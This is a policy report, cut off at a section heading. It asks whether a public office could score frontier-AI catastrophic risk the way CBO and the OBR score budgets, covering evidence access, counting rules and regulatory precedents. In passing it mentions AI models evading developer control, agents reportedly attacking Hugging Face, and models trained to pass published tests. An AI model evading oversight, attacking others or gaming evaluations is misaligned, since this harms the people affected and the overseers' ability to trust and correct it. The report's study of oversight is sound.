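# Scoring AI catastrophic risk like a budget: where the comparison with fiscal scoring offices fails and what survives

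## Fiscal scorers, AI risk scorers and the analogy between them

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of the government of the day, that forecasts or assesses the public finances. The main examples in this report are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in the United Kingdom. Each makes its own estimates of what a government or legislature plans to tax and spend, so that lawmakers and voters do not have to rely on figures from the people proposing the plan. An official estimate like this is called a score, and the scored party is whoever made the plan or claim being estimated.

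A similar arrangement is possible for AI. The companies that build the most capable AI systems assess for themselves whether those systems could contribute to mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and the law in some places now requires them to. A public body could take a developer's estimate and produce its own. In this report, "AI risk office" refers to that hypothetical body.

### What a fiscal council does

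Viney and Poole (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in Comparative Constitutional Perspective*, quote the International Monetary Fund's fuller definition of a fiscal council as a permanent agency with a mandate to assess a government's fiscal policies, plans and performance, publicly and free of partisan influence. It may also supply forecasts or estimate the cost of new policies. By that definition, there were 39 councils at the end of 2016. A few are old (Belgium's dates from 1936), but the number more than tripled after the financial crisis of 2008–9.

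The literature repeatedly gives two reasons for having fiscal scorers. One is deficit bias. Politicians win votes by spending now and leave later voters to pay, and governments tend to be too optimistic in forecasting their own economies. The other is information asymmetry, since the executive knows far more about the budget than the legislature or the public does. Both have a counterpart in AI. A developer that wants to sell a system has a motive to think it safe, and it knows more about the system than any outsider. The evidence of bias is stronger in the fiscal case. The OECD economies taken together ran deficits for almost all of the three decades to 2007, whereas the developer's bias is mostly an inference from its incentives.

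Congress created CBO in 1974 so that it would not have to rely on the executive branch for budget information, since the Office of Management and Budget works for the President. Congress also decides what CBO works on. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, its chief duty is to the Budget Committees of the two chambers, and CBO (2026) lists the committees on appropriations and taxation as the next priority. Many scores need no request, because the law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO produces 600 to 800 estimates a year for ordinary bills and about 400 more for uncontroversial bills that the House considers on a fast track. Committee staff also ask for preliminary estimates while drafting, and CBO keeps those confidential until the proposal becomes public.

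CBO mainly produces projections of totals, such as next year's deficit, and estimates of how a bill would change them. Its standard projections cover ten years and assume that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place. CBO stresses that these projections are not predictions. They serve as the baseline against which it measures a bill's effect.

A cost estimate is the estimated change from the baseline due to one bill or measure. Suppose a benefit would cost 100 billion dollars in some future year under the baseline, and a bill to widen eligibility would raise that to 104 billion. The bill's score for that year is 4 billion dollars. When the year is over, the accounts will show what the benefit cost, but not what it would have cost without the bill.

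The OBR, by contrast, is the government's own official forecaster, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, which says the judgements behind the forecasts, including any on the economic effects of AI, are for the OBR to make. Ministers set it up in 2010, and legislation put it on a statutory basis the following year. At a Budget, the Treasury costs its own measures and the OBR scrutinises those costings, much as an AI risk office would scrutinise a developer's risk estimate. The OBR also has a statutory duty to report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and for this it draws on bodies including the Bank of England, the Chief Medical Officer and the Climate Change Committee. The conclusions are the collective view of its independent committee members, and the Treasury has to respond. The Treasury responded to the September 2024 report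 in June 2025, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025). Laura van Geest, who led the Dutch equivalent, the CPB, told a UK parliamentary committee that the CPB's remit was broader than the OBR's.

### The four steps of the work

Whatever its mandate, a fiscal council works in four steps, and CBO documents them best. In the first, gathering evidence, CBO's analysts study the programmes, read the research literature, work through data from the statistical agencies (national accounts, labour surveys, tax statistics, health spending) and consult outside experts, including a standing panel of economists.

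Then they apply counting rules, which determine what goes into the number. CBO scores a bill as written and ignores any amendments that may follow. It counts how people would respond, such as farmers growing different crops under a new farm policy or people starting to claim a benefit after its terms change. By long-standing convention, it usually leaves out effects on the size of the whole economy. CBO explains that these rules come from the Budget Act of 1974, a 1985 deficit-control law, House and Senate rules, and the 1967 report of a presidential commission on budget concepts. The Budget Committees, CBO and the President's budget office worked out others together. Scored parties therefore helped write the rules, and people still argue about them, especially baselines, but an analyst usually knows which convention applies.

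The third step is to publish a figure. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, explains the basis of the estimate, posts it on its website and makes no policy recommendations. The figure is advisory, and the Budget Committees enforce budget rules.

The last step is the check. CBO regularly compares its projections with actual outcomes, publishes the comparison and explains its revisions.

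### The AI counterpart

Before releasing a system, a developer might state that the system has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to a catastrophe over the next year. The AI risk office would examine the system and the developer's tests, apply rules about which harms count, and publish its own figure, say one in 1,000. (Both numbers are invented.) If the office counts only the danger the system adds, its figure is a marginal risk, which corresponds to a fiscal scorer's cost estimate. The chance of an AI catastrophe from all systems together in a given year would correspond to a projection.

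A score like this needs a definition of the event. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the largest AI models, provides one. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

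- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

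The definition gives numbers for harm, fifty people and one billion dollars, but not for likelihood. It uses the phrase "foreseeable and material", and two competent people could disagree about whether one chance in 10,000 meets that standard. The law also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which is a rudimentary counting rule about the baseline. A deficit takes some value every year, while an incident on this scale either happens or does not. Catastrophic risk, as the quantity an AI risk office would score, is the probability of very large harm of this sort from an AI system.

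### What developers must produce today

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions it takes. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the office about in writing. It must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

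None of these duties requires a probability estimate. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers simply have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risk. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and will publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027, but it has no duty to make a new estimate of the risk.

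The European Union comes closer. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting those duties. Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories work through scenarios of how a harm could come about (systemic risk modelling) and then estimate its probability and severity (systemic risk estimation). The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so the format does not require a number. The Code's examples include a rating of "moderate", "unlikely" next to "high" impact, and a percentage range next to a range of damage in euros.

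Signatories also don't have to base release decisions on the estimate. They sort risks into tiers according to what the model can do, and risk estimates are an optional addition. The Code does require one forecast. For each risk with tiers, providers estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They give a range of dates or, if they prefer, a probability distribution. Unlike a catastrophe, that event will often happen, and someone could then check the forecast.

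The Code calls for modelling and estimation methods that are at least "state of the art". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the Code does not define the term and that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. The obvious candidate is probabilistic risk assessment, which the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study applied at large scale in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined these into an overall figure. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, and Jackson and colleagues think this is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. They compare two newer proposals, one that estimates risk scenario by scenario and one that sets risk thresholds with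 Bayesian networks, which map how the probability of one event depends on others. Both proposals leave open questions about structure, evidence and validation.

Other jurisdictions add little on this point. New York's RAISE Act uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office. That office might later require more. China requires security assessments before public-facing generative AI is released, and one of its recommended standards sets quantitative thresholds for evaluations, but Zhang and colleagues judge that these measures mainly address content and security harms. As of October 2026,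 none of these laws and codes requires a developer to state a numerical probability of catastrophe, though a developer may volunteer one.

Two US federal proposals would move closer to an AI risk office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a scheme in which a federal director would license and oversee independent verification organisations for frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would send detailed information about advanced systems, including their weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), to a new Department of Energy programme. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable commentary from a research institute that works on extreme AI risk, the programme would analyse this material and contribute to recommendations for Congress. It would therefore serve the legislature,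 as CBO does, although CBO makes no recommendations.

### The analogy as an argument

No published proposal for an AI risk office seems to name the CBO or the OBR as its model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead draws on nuclear governance, with an international inspection agency and a domestic requirement for a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, much like those required for nuclear power stations. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to a UK parliamentary inquiry, proposed eight risk units inside government, with a deputy national security adviser and an Office for Risk Management as a second line. Both plans are chiefly about controlling risk, whereas a fiscal council publishes a number and leaves others to decide what to do about it.

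The case for copying it therefore has to stand on its merits. The argument below has one premise for each step of the work.

1. The office can get the evidence: it can learn enough about a developer's system to form its own estimate, and does not merely rework the developer's.
2. There are agreed counting rules, so that two competent estimators with the same evidence count the same harms over the same period against the same baseline.
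3. The figure can guide decisions, because it is definite enough, and reaches the right people early enough, for them to act on it.
4. Outcomes correct the office: events show which of its figures were wrong, often enough and soon enough for it to improve.

If all four hold, an AI risk office could do for catastrophic risk what a fiscal council does for budgets.

A legislature could establish the first three, at least in form, by granting powers of inspection, requiring a single method, and attaching a consequence to any figure above a limit. But it cannot supply outcomes to check the estimates against. Budgets produce a deficit or surplus every year, while a catastrophe on SB 53's scale may not occur for decades. Until one does, an office that estimated a risk of one in 1,000 and a developer that estimated one in 10,000 would both look right. Agreed rules would still make their figures comparable,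 but nobody would learn which was more accurate.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that fiscal councils are useful because they complete all four steps, which is open to doubt. A council may be useful mainly because it publishes a number that the scored party did not write. In that case, an AI risk office could fail on outcomes and still be worth having. But if councils are useful because they have a record of checked forecasts, the office would lack what makes people believe a fiscal council.

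## Getting the evidence from the party being scored

The case for an AI risk office assumes that the office can get the evidence it needs. Fiscal councils get theirs from governments, which are less forthcoming than anyone using the councils as a model is likely to assume. CBO and the OBR have strong legal rights to information, but both have had trouble using them. In 2024 the OBR found out that the Treasury had left billions of pounds of expected spending out of what it passed on.

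### How CBO gets its data

CBO starts with the statistical agencies' public data. According to CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021), this includes survey files on individual people and households, with identifying details removed. If public data cannot answer a question, an analyst asks the department that runs the programme, and that is often enough. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, gives CBO its own enrolment projections.

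More sensitive material, such as student aid applications, usually needs a formal agreement. Analysts and lawyers on both sides settle who may see the data, how CBO will protect it and sometimes which topics CBO may study with it. In 2021 CBO had more than 20 such agreements in force. Each took its staff between 5 and 60 hours of work, but reaching a signed agreement took anywhere from less than a month to, in extenuating circumstances, five years. CBO therefore uses restricted data mostly for long or recurring projects, and much less for work with short deadlines.

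Section 201(d) of the Budget Act of 1974 requires executive agencies to give CBO whatever information its Director determines to be necessary. For fifty years the section exempted material whose disclosure would break another law. Agencies could also be slow, and CBO reported that delays were more common when an agency received a request for the first time or when the request concerned the cost of a policy the agency did not support. CBO does not accuse anyone of stalling, and it notes that internal reviews may make the information more accurate. Still, an agency that dislikes a bill can leave CBO with weaker evidence by delaying. In a later letter, CBO warned that changing rules at the agencies can "delay, weaken, or block access to information".

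Congress rewrote the section in 2024 through the *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, which removed the exemption and requires agencies to hand over material "with or without written agreement", provided that CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency would have to. A second law lets agencies give CBO a person's records without that person's consent, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act"* (2024). The first law leaves room for bargaining. When he signed it, Biden wrote in *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024) that agencies could still negotiate written agreements with CBO and that the executive branch would go on weighing congressional requests against the need to protect sensitive information.

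Wider access also makes the scorer a more attractive target for attackers. After a security incident at CBO, the Data Foundation urged Congress, in its *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident*, to consider whether CBO needs more safeguards before it takes in more sensitive data. The same concern would apply more strongly to an office that held the details of an AI developer's defences.

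The plans CBO scores come from Congress, while executive agencies hold most of the data, so the evidence often comes from someone other than the plan's author. An AI risk office would lack this advantage, because an AI developer would both write the plan and hold the evidence.

### How the OBR gets its data

The OBR's position is closer to that of an AI risk office, because the government it scores also holds the data. On paper, its powers are broad. According to the OBR's *Review of the March 2024 forecast for departmental expenditure limits* (2024), a 2011 act gives it a right of access to all government information it may reasonably require, and a memorandum of understanding requires officials to alert it in good time if a forecast appears to be going off track.

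For taxes and welfare benefits, the work goes as follows:

1. The OBR sends departments its forecasts of earnings, employment and other economic variables.
2. The departments put these into models that they own and run themselves. The tax authority has most of the tax models, and the Department for Work and Pensions has most of the welfare ones.
3. Officials present the results to the OBR at meetings called challenge panels, where they compare each model's estimates with the latest recorded figures.
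4. The OBR may ask for changes to the assumptions, and the process repeats over several rounds before a Budget.

The Treasury's costings of new policies go through similar rounds until the OBR certifies them.

The scored party therefore does much of the calculating. By contrast, CBO makes its own economic, revenue and spending forecasts and has more than five times as many staff as the OBR, as former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf explained in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). At the same session, Laura van Geest said that the OBR "really leans on the Treasury".

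Challenge panels give the OBR something to test when there is a model and a recent outcome to examine, but departmental budgets had neither. About 40 per cent of UK public spending falls under departmental expenditure limits, cash ceilings the Treasury sets for each department. Until 2024 the Treasury gave the OBR the totals, and the OBR subtracted an allowance for underspending, since departments usually spend a little less than their limit. The Treasury also supplied the evidence for the size of that allowance.

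### What the Treasury did not tell the OBR

The OBR's forecast, published with the Budget of 6 March 2024, put day-to-day departmental spending for the coming year at 430 billion pounds, assuming departments would underspend by 2.9 billion. Labour won the general election in July, and on 29 July the new government published an audit which found that departments were on course to spend 21.9 billion pounds more than the March plans allowed. The OBR, which had learned of the figure only the week before, opened a review the same day.

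The review found that when the challenge panel met on 8 February, the Treasury already knew of 9.5 billion pounds of net pressures on budgets but did not share them. Readers can check that number against the Treasury's figures in *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 DEL forecast* (2024).

| Billion pounds, for 2024–25 | 8 February | 6 March, after Budget decisions | July |
|---|---|---|---|
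| Pressure on departments' budgets | 23.8 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| Less the central reserve | −12.7 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Less the Treasury's allowance for pressures that would shrink | −4.6 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| Excess over spending plans | 6.5 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| Plus the underspend that the OBR assumed | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Excess over the OBR's forecast | 9.5 | 16.3 | 21.9 |

The figures add up, apart from 0.1 billion of rounding in the first column, and they show that the 9.5 billion has two parts. In February the Treasury expected spending to exceed its plans by 6.5 billion. The other 2.9 billion comes from the OBR's assumption that departments would spend less than planned, which nobody with the Treasury's information would have assumed.

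The 9.5 billion is less than half of the 21.9 billion in the July audit, and some of the difference could not have been known in February. Between March and July the expected cost of new pay awards rose from 4.1 to 9.4 billion, mainly because independent pay review bodies recommended increases of 5 to 6 per cent when the Treasury had expected 3 to 4 per cent. But the Treasury's estimate had already reached 15.3 billion by Budget day, excluding the Budget's own decisions, as departments finished their planning for the year. The OBR's forecast had closed before then, so it is unclear how much of the later increase the OBR could have used.

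The OBR later concluded that, with the missing information, it would very likely have dropped the underspend assumption and forecast materially higher spending, but it could not say how much higher. Hughes (2024), the OBR's chair, explained in *OBR Review of the March 2024 Forecast for Departmental Expenditure Limits* that nobody can recreate the further conversations that information would have started.

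The review examined whether Treasury officials had met their legal obligation to share information, and did not consider the conduct of ministers. The non-executive members who oversaw it also found fault with the OBR. Departments had stayed close to their limits in the past, so discussions of this part of the forecast were less formal and less detailed than those of other parts, and the OBR may not have pressed hard enough.

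The case shows that a right of access to all information is weak when the scorer does not know that a particular spreadsheet exists. It does not show that governments routinely mislead their scorers, since the missing 9.5 billion was only about 2 per cent of the spending in question. The information came out because an election put the Treasury under ministers who had a reason to publish it. A private company has no equivalent, except perhaps a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

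To address this, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised in a letter released by HM Treasury (2024) to change the rules so that the Treasury must give the OBR an assessment of total pressures on departments, which the OBR may then question. The OBR's review also proposed that the Treasury formally sign off what it provides and that the OBR meet departments' finance directors independently. The OBR would need more staff for this.

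### What an AI risk office would need

An AI risk office would need at least four kinds of evidence, and developers hold nearly all of it.

| Evidence | What the office would use it for | Who holds it | Why the holder might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including a version without safeguards | Running its own tests of what the model can do | The developer, with limited access for some outside evaluators | Theft of the weights, trade secrets |
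| Unpublished test results, including abandoned tests | Seeing how often, and how hard, the developer looked for danger | The developer | Trade secrets, use in lawsuits |
| Incident logs, including near misses | Counting failures that did no great harm | The developer, and sometimes its customers | Lawsuits, customers' privacy |
| Details of safeguards | Judging how hard they are to get around | The developer | Attackers could use them |

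Trade secrets are the easiest reason for developers to give for withholding evidence, but fiscal scoring already has a way to handle them. CBO sees confidential, commercially valuable data on the rebates that drug companies pay on medicines bought through Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. CBO's staff face the same penalties for leaking the data as staff at the federal agency that supplies them. But that agency has the data because it runs the programmes, and no agency holds similar data on frontier models.

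Security is a better reason for a developer to withhold evidence. An exact account of how a model recognises requests for help with a pathogen would also show people how to evade detection, and keeping a copy of the weights in a second building gives thieves another place to steal them from. An office could address part of this problem by testing models on the developer's own computers, as CBO sometimes does with data on another agency's systems, but it would then depend on the developer for its working conditions.

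Legal liability has no close counterpart in budgeting. A Treasury official who underestimates a cost may embarrass a minister, but if a developer records a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster and releases the model anyway, a court may later read that record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that under SB 53 a developer also faces fines of up to one million dollars for breaking its own published framework. A company's lawyers would therefore have reason to prefer a vague framework and few written records.

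The published frameworks do look much like that. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest 34 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores cover written commitments, not practice, so a company may do more than it promises, though an outsider could not tell.

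Outsiders can make their own fiscal estimates because tax rates and benefit rules are law, the accounts are public, and many of the survey files that CBO uses can be downloaded. In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies assesses parties' election promises without any right of access to the Treasury. Outside estimates are usually rougher than official ones, and outsiders cannot reproduce an official score exactly. *Written Testimony of Demian Brady* supported a bill that would make CBO publish enough data and modelling for others to replicate its work, and explain why it was withholding anything it could not release. Outsiders can try the released version of a frontier model through the developer's own service, but they cannot see the version without safeguards, the tests that the developer ran or the logs of what went wrong. The developer's figure would have to come from these inputs.

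### How a developer can choose the evidence

A developer can also shape the estimate without hiding any test results, because it decides which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, and when to stop testing.

Suppose that a model can complete some dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts (an invented figure). A developer that tries ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), while one that tries a hundred times has only a 0.6 per cent chance. Both could truthfully report that they tested the model for this danger. If the first developer runs five separate batches of ten attempts, the chance that at least one batch shows no successes is 99 per cent, and it could publish that batch. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that finds a fault in its test software will naturally rerun the test, and it may look harder for faults after a result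 it does not like.

An AI risk office would therefore need a record of every test, including those that produced nothing. Several countries have partly solved this problem in medicine by requiring companies to register clinical trials before they know the results. A register of dangerous-capability tests could work similarly, but it would not make developers test for dangers they preferred not to study. Some of the evidence is missing because nobody has produced it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that the use of standard documents describing a model's purpose and limits is uneven.

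The OBR's underspend assumption had a similar origin. The Treasury supplied evidence for underspending and left out the evidence against it, so it did not need to give a false number.

### Access to AI developers in late 2026

Most outside access to frontier models is still voluntary. Developers have given models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, before release, and a few independent organisations, including METR, also test them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University writes that these groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that governments rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. Hadfield has a stake in one alternative, the licensed private verifiers in the proposed Great American AI Act, which she helped to develop,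 but the dependence on negotiation is clear enough. METR's August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and an outsider could not have studied that from published material.

In September 2026, two AI companies promised outside evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could learn of tests that no published report mentions, and so avoid the kind of information gap that hurt the OBR. But the company can withdraw its invitation, and the evaluator's independence depends on whether it can choose what to examine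 and publish findings that the company dislikes.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported. An auditor therefore has no one to complain to if a company refuses its requests. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but creating an office does not by itself give it a right to see the companies' evidence.

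Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a similar duty in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Under that proposal, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Such an audit can find that a company did everything it promised without testing whether its risk estimate was right. The developer would still decide which parts of its public report to redact for security or trade secrets, categories that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. She recommends that developers file a complete copy confidentially with a regulator and that someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions.

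OpenAI's framework would also require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan points out that the government lacks things it would need for its own evaluations, including access to the models, the newest methods and the developers' specialists. It also has things that developers lack, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but it would have to work out how to share them with the evaluators. So evidence would have to pass in both directions. Hadfield describes a dispute in which the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model called Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence.

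The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, or that gives incorrect or misleading information, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A request has to specify what the Commission wants, so the Commission has to know what to ask for, as the OBR did. The Code of Practice helps, because developers that sign it send the Commission a report on each model's risks without being asked.

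### Bank stress tests

Two US regulators already take confidential evidence from private firms and produce their own figures from it. One is the Federal Reserve, which tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its method has four main steps.

First, banks with at least 100 billion dollars of assets file data in a standard format, often loan by loan, with details such as the borrower's credit score and the value of the mortgaged property. At the largest banks, the chief financial officer must attest to the figures. Second, the Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables. Third, the Federal Reserve runs each bank's data through its own models, which are the same for every bank, and estimates losses, income and remaining capital over nine quarters. Fourth, it publishes the results by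 bank, which help determine how much capital each bank must hold. The largest banks also run their own tests, which gives two estimates of the same thing.

When a bank's data on a set of loans are missing or too poor to use, the Federal Reserve can assign those loans a high loss rate, such as one near the top of the range across other banks. A bank that withholds evidence can therefore expect a worse score. In March 2024, the OBR unknowingly did the opposite when it assumed an underspend because it had no evidence of overspending.

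Banks have objected to the Federal Reserve's own secrecy. For years it disclosed only part of how its models worked, partly to keep banks from arranging their loans to suit the models. Banking and business groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging two years of results to make capital requirements steadier. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and inviting comment on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to keep banks' current capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first take comments on the models into account. An AI risk office would face the same pressure to disclose its methods, and would have more reason to resist, since a developer could train an AI model to pass a published test.

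The Federal Reserve also faces an easier question in its stress test than an AI risk office would. It estimates what would happen to a bank in a recession, not how likely the recession is, and it has long records of how borrowers behave when they lose their jobs. An AI risk office could ask a similar conditional question, such as how much a model would help a determined attacker who had got past its safeguards, but it would have far less history to draw on.

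### The nuclear regulator's plant models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own risk model of each operating nuclear power plant. Plant owners also have models, built with the method used in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The NRC's models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, follow a common format that its staff developed with Idaho National Laboratory.

Each model begins with possible mishaps, such as the loss of electricity from outside the plant. For each mishap, it lists the safety systems that would have to work and the probability that each would fail. Analysts base the model on the particular plant's design and on failure rates observed across the industry. The main output is the core damage frequency, the yearly probability of serious damage to the reactor core.

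The NRC can then put a number on a fault. Suppose that inspectors discover that a backup diesel generator was broken for a tenth of a year. Suppose also that the normal core damage frequency is 0.00002 a year, or one in 50,000, and that it rises to 0.0002 when the generator cannot start. (These numbers are invented.) The analyst sets the generator to "failed" in the model and calculates the extra risk:

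(0.0002 − 0.00002) × 0.1 = 0.000018

The fault added about one chance in 55,000 of core damage. This is a marginal risk, much as a cost estimate for a bill covers the cost the bill would add. The plant's owner can present its own calculation and dispute the NRC's assumptions, but the NRC decides which figure to use.

The NRC gets evidence from inspectors as well as forms. It stations them at every operating plant, and the rules require owners to give them the same access that regular employees have. An inspector can notice that a pump has been under repair for a long time without knowing in advance which document would mention it.

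NRC analysts compare their models with the owners' models and look into the differences, so the NRC's models are not wholly independent. The same would have to be true of an AI risk office, at least at first. But a reactor's pumps and valves change slowly, and engineers can list most of the ways they fail, whereas Jackson and colleagues doubted that anyone could make such a list for general-purpose AI.

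### Which powers carry over

The confidentiality rules carry over from fiscal scoring with little change. Like CBO's staff, the staff of an AI risk office could face the same penalties for a leak as the people who gave them the information. The duty to volunteer information also carries over, and the OBR's experience suggests that this duty matters more than the right to request it. A developer would have to list its tests and known problems before the office asked for them, and a named executive would sign the list.

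The right of access that fiscal scoring offices have would not work on AI developers, because it covers only government information. CBO can require answers from executive agencies, and the OBR from the Treasury, but neither office's statute compels private companies to hand over information. That power has to come from regulation like that of banking or nuclear power, where a firm that refuses to cooperate risks losing its permission to operate. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to operate, and the EU uses fines instead of a licence.

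A scoring office could follow the Federal Reserve by having developers report test results and incidents on a standard form, and by making an unfavourable assumption wherever a developer leaves a gap. It could also use resident inspectors and its own risk model, as the NRC does. Embedded evaluators could become something like those inspectors if a law gave them the right to stay. The office is less likely to be able to build a useful risk model, and Hadfield argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the tests needed to call a system safe do not yet exist.

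The office would also need access before a model was finished. CBO can wait months for a Social Security file because the program will still be running when the file arrives. A developer may release a model and begin replacing it in the time CBO has sometimes needed to agree on terms for data access.

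## The rules for what is counted

Even with all the evidence it wanted, an AI risk office would have to decide what to count, and two offices with the same evidence could publish very different figures if they decided differently. Budget offices face the same decisions, and in the United States, Congress and the scorers have written most of them down.

### What makes two budget scores comparable

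A CBO score is an amount of money for each fiscal year, with a total over a ten-year window. Because scores share a unit and a window, a reader can compare a farm bill with a tax bill.

Section 257 of the *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985* (Budget Counsel's text) defines the baseline. Its starting principle is that tax and benefit laws will operate as written. If the law ends an income tax cut in a certain year, CBO has to assume that it will end then. But the section also makes exceptions. After a hearing in November 2025, Representative Ben Cline asked CBO to list them and say what they were worth. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gave these amounts for the January 2025 baseline, excluding interest.

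| What CBO must assume, whatever current law provides | Effect on projected deficits, 2026–35 |
|---|---|
| Most expiring programmes that cost over 50 million dollars a year will continue | +1.8 trillion dollars, of which food stamps make up 1.1 trillion |
| Social Security pensions and highway programmes will pay out in full after their trust funds run dry | +1.7 trillion |
| Expiring excise taxes that feed trust funds will continue | −0.4 trillion |
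| Total | +3.1 trillion |

CBO must also project that the spending Congress votes on each year will keep pace with inflation. Without that rule, the projected ten-year deficit would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller and would be a poor guide to future borrowing. The "current law" baseline is therefore partly a convention, useful for comparing bills because it is the same for all of them.

Besides the baseline, scoring uses more detailed rules. *Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), issued by the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), contains sixteen, on matters such as leases, asset sales and uncashed cheques. OMB, CBO and the two Budget Committees use these rules and can change one only if all four agree.

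Some of the rules leave out effects that the scorers themselves expect. If a law pays for more administrators, for instance, the scorers cannot count any savings or extra revenue those administrators bring in. In March 2025, Congress took back $20.2 billion it had given the IRS for enforcement. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) estimates that tax collections will fall as a result, but does not count the loss because the scoring rules exclude it.

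CBO also uses a convention in place of a probability when the administration formally proposes a regulation. It typically includes 50 per cent of the estimated effect in its baseline, then the full effect once the regulation is final. The 50 per cent allows for doubt about whether the change will happen and what form it will take, but it is not an estimate of each proposal's chances. Anyone reading the baseline can know that CBO used it.

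In Britain, many of the rules for what is counted come from the national accounts, in which statisticians record the economy under internationally agreed definitions. The OBR forecasts government borrowing as the Office for National Statistics defines it, so the forecast and the later outcome use the same definition.

### The 2025 tax bill, scored twice

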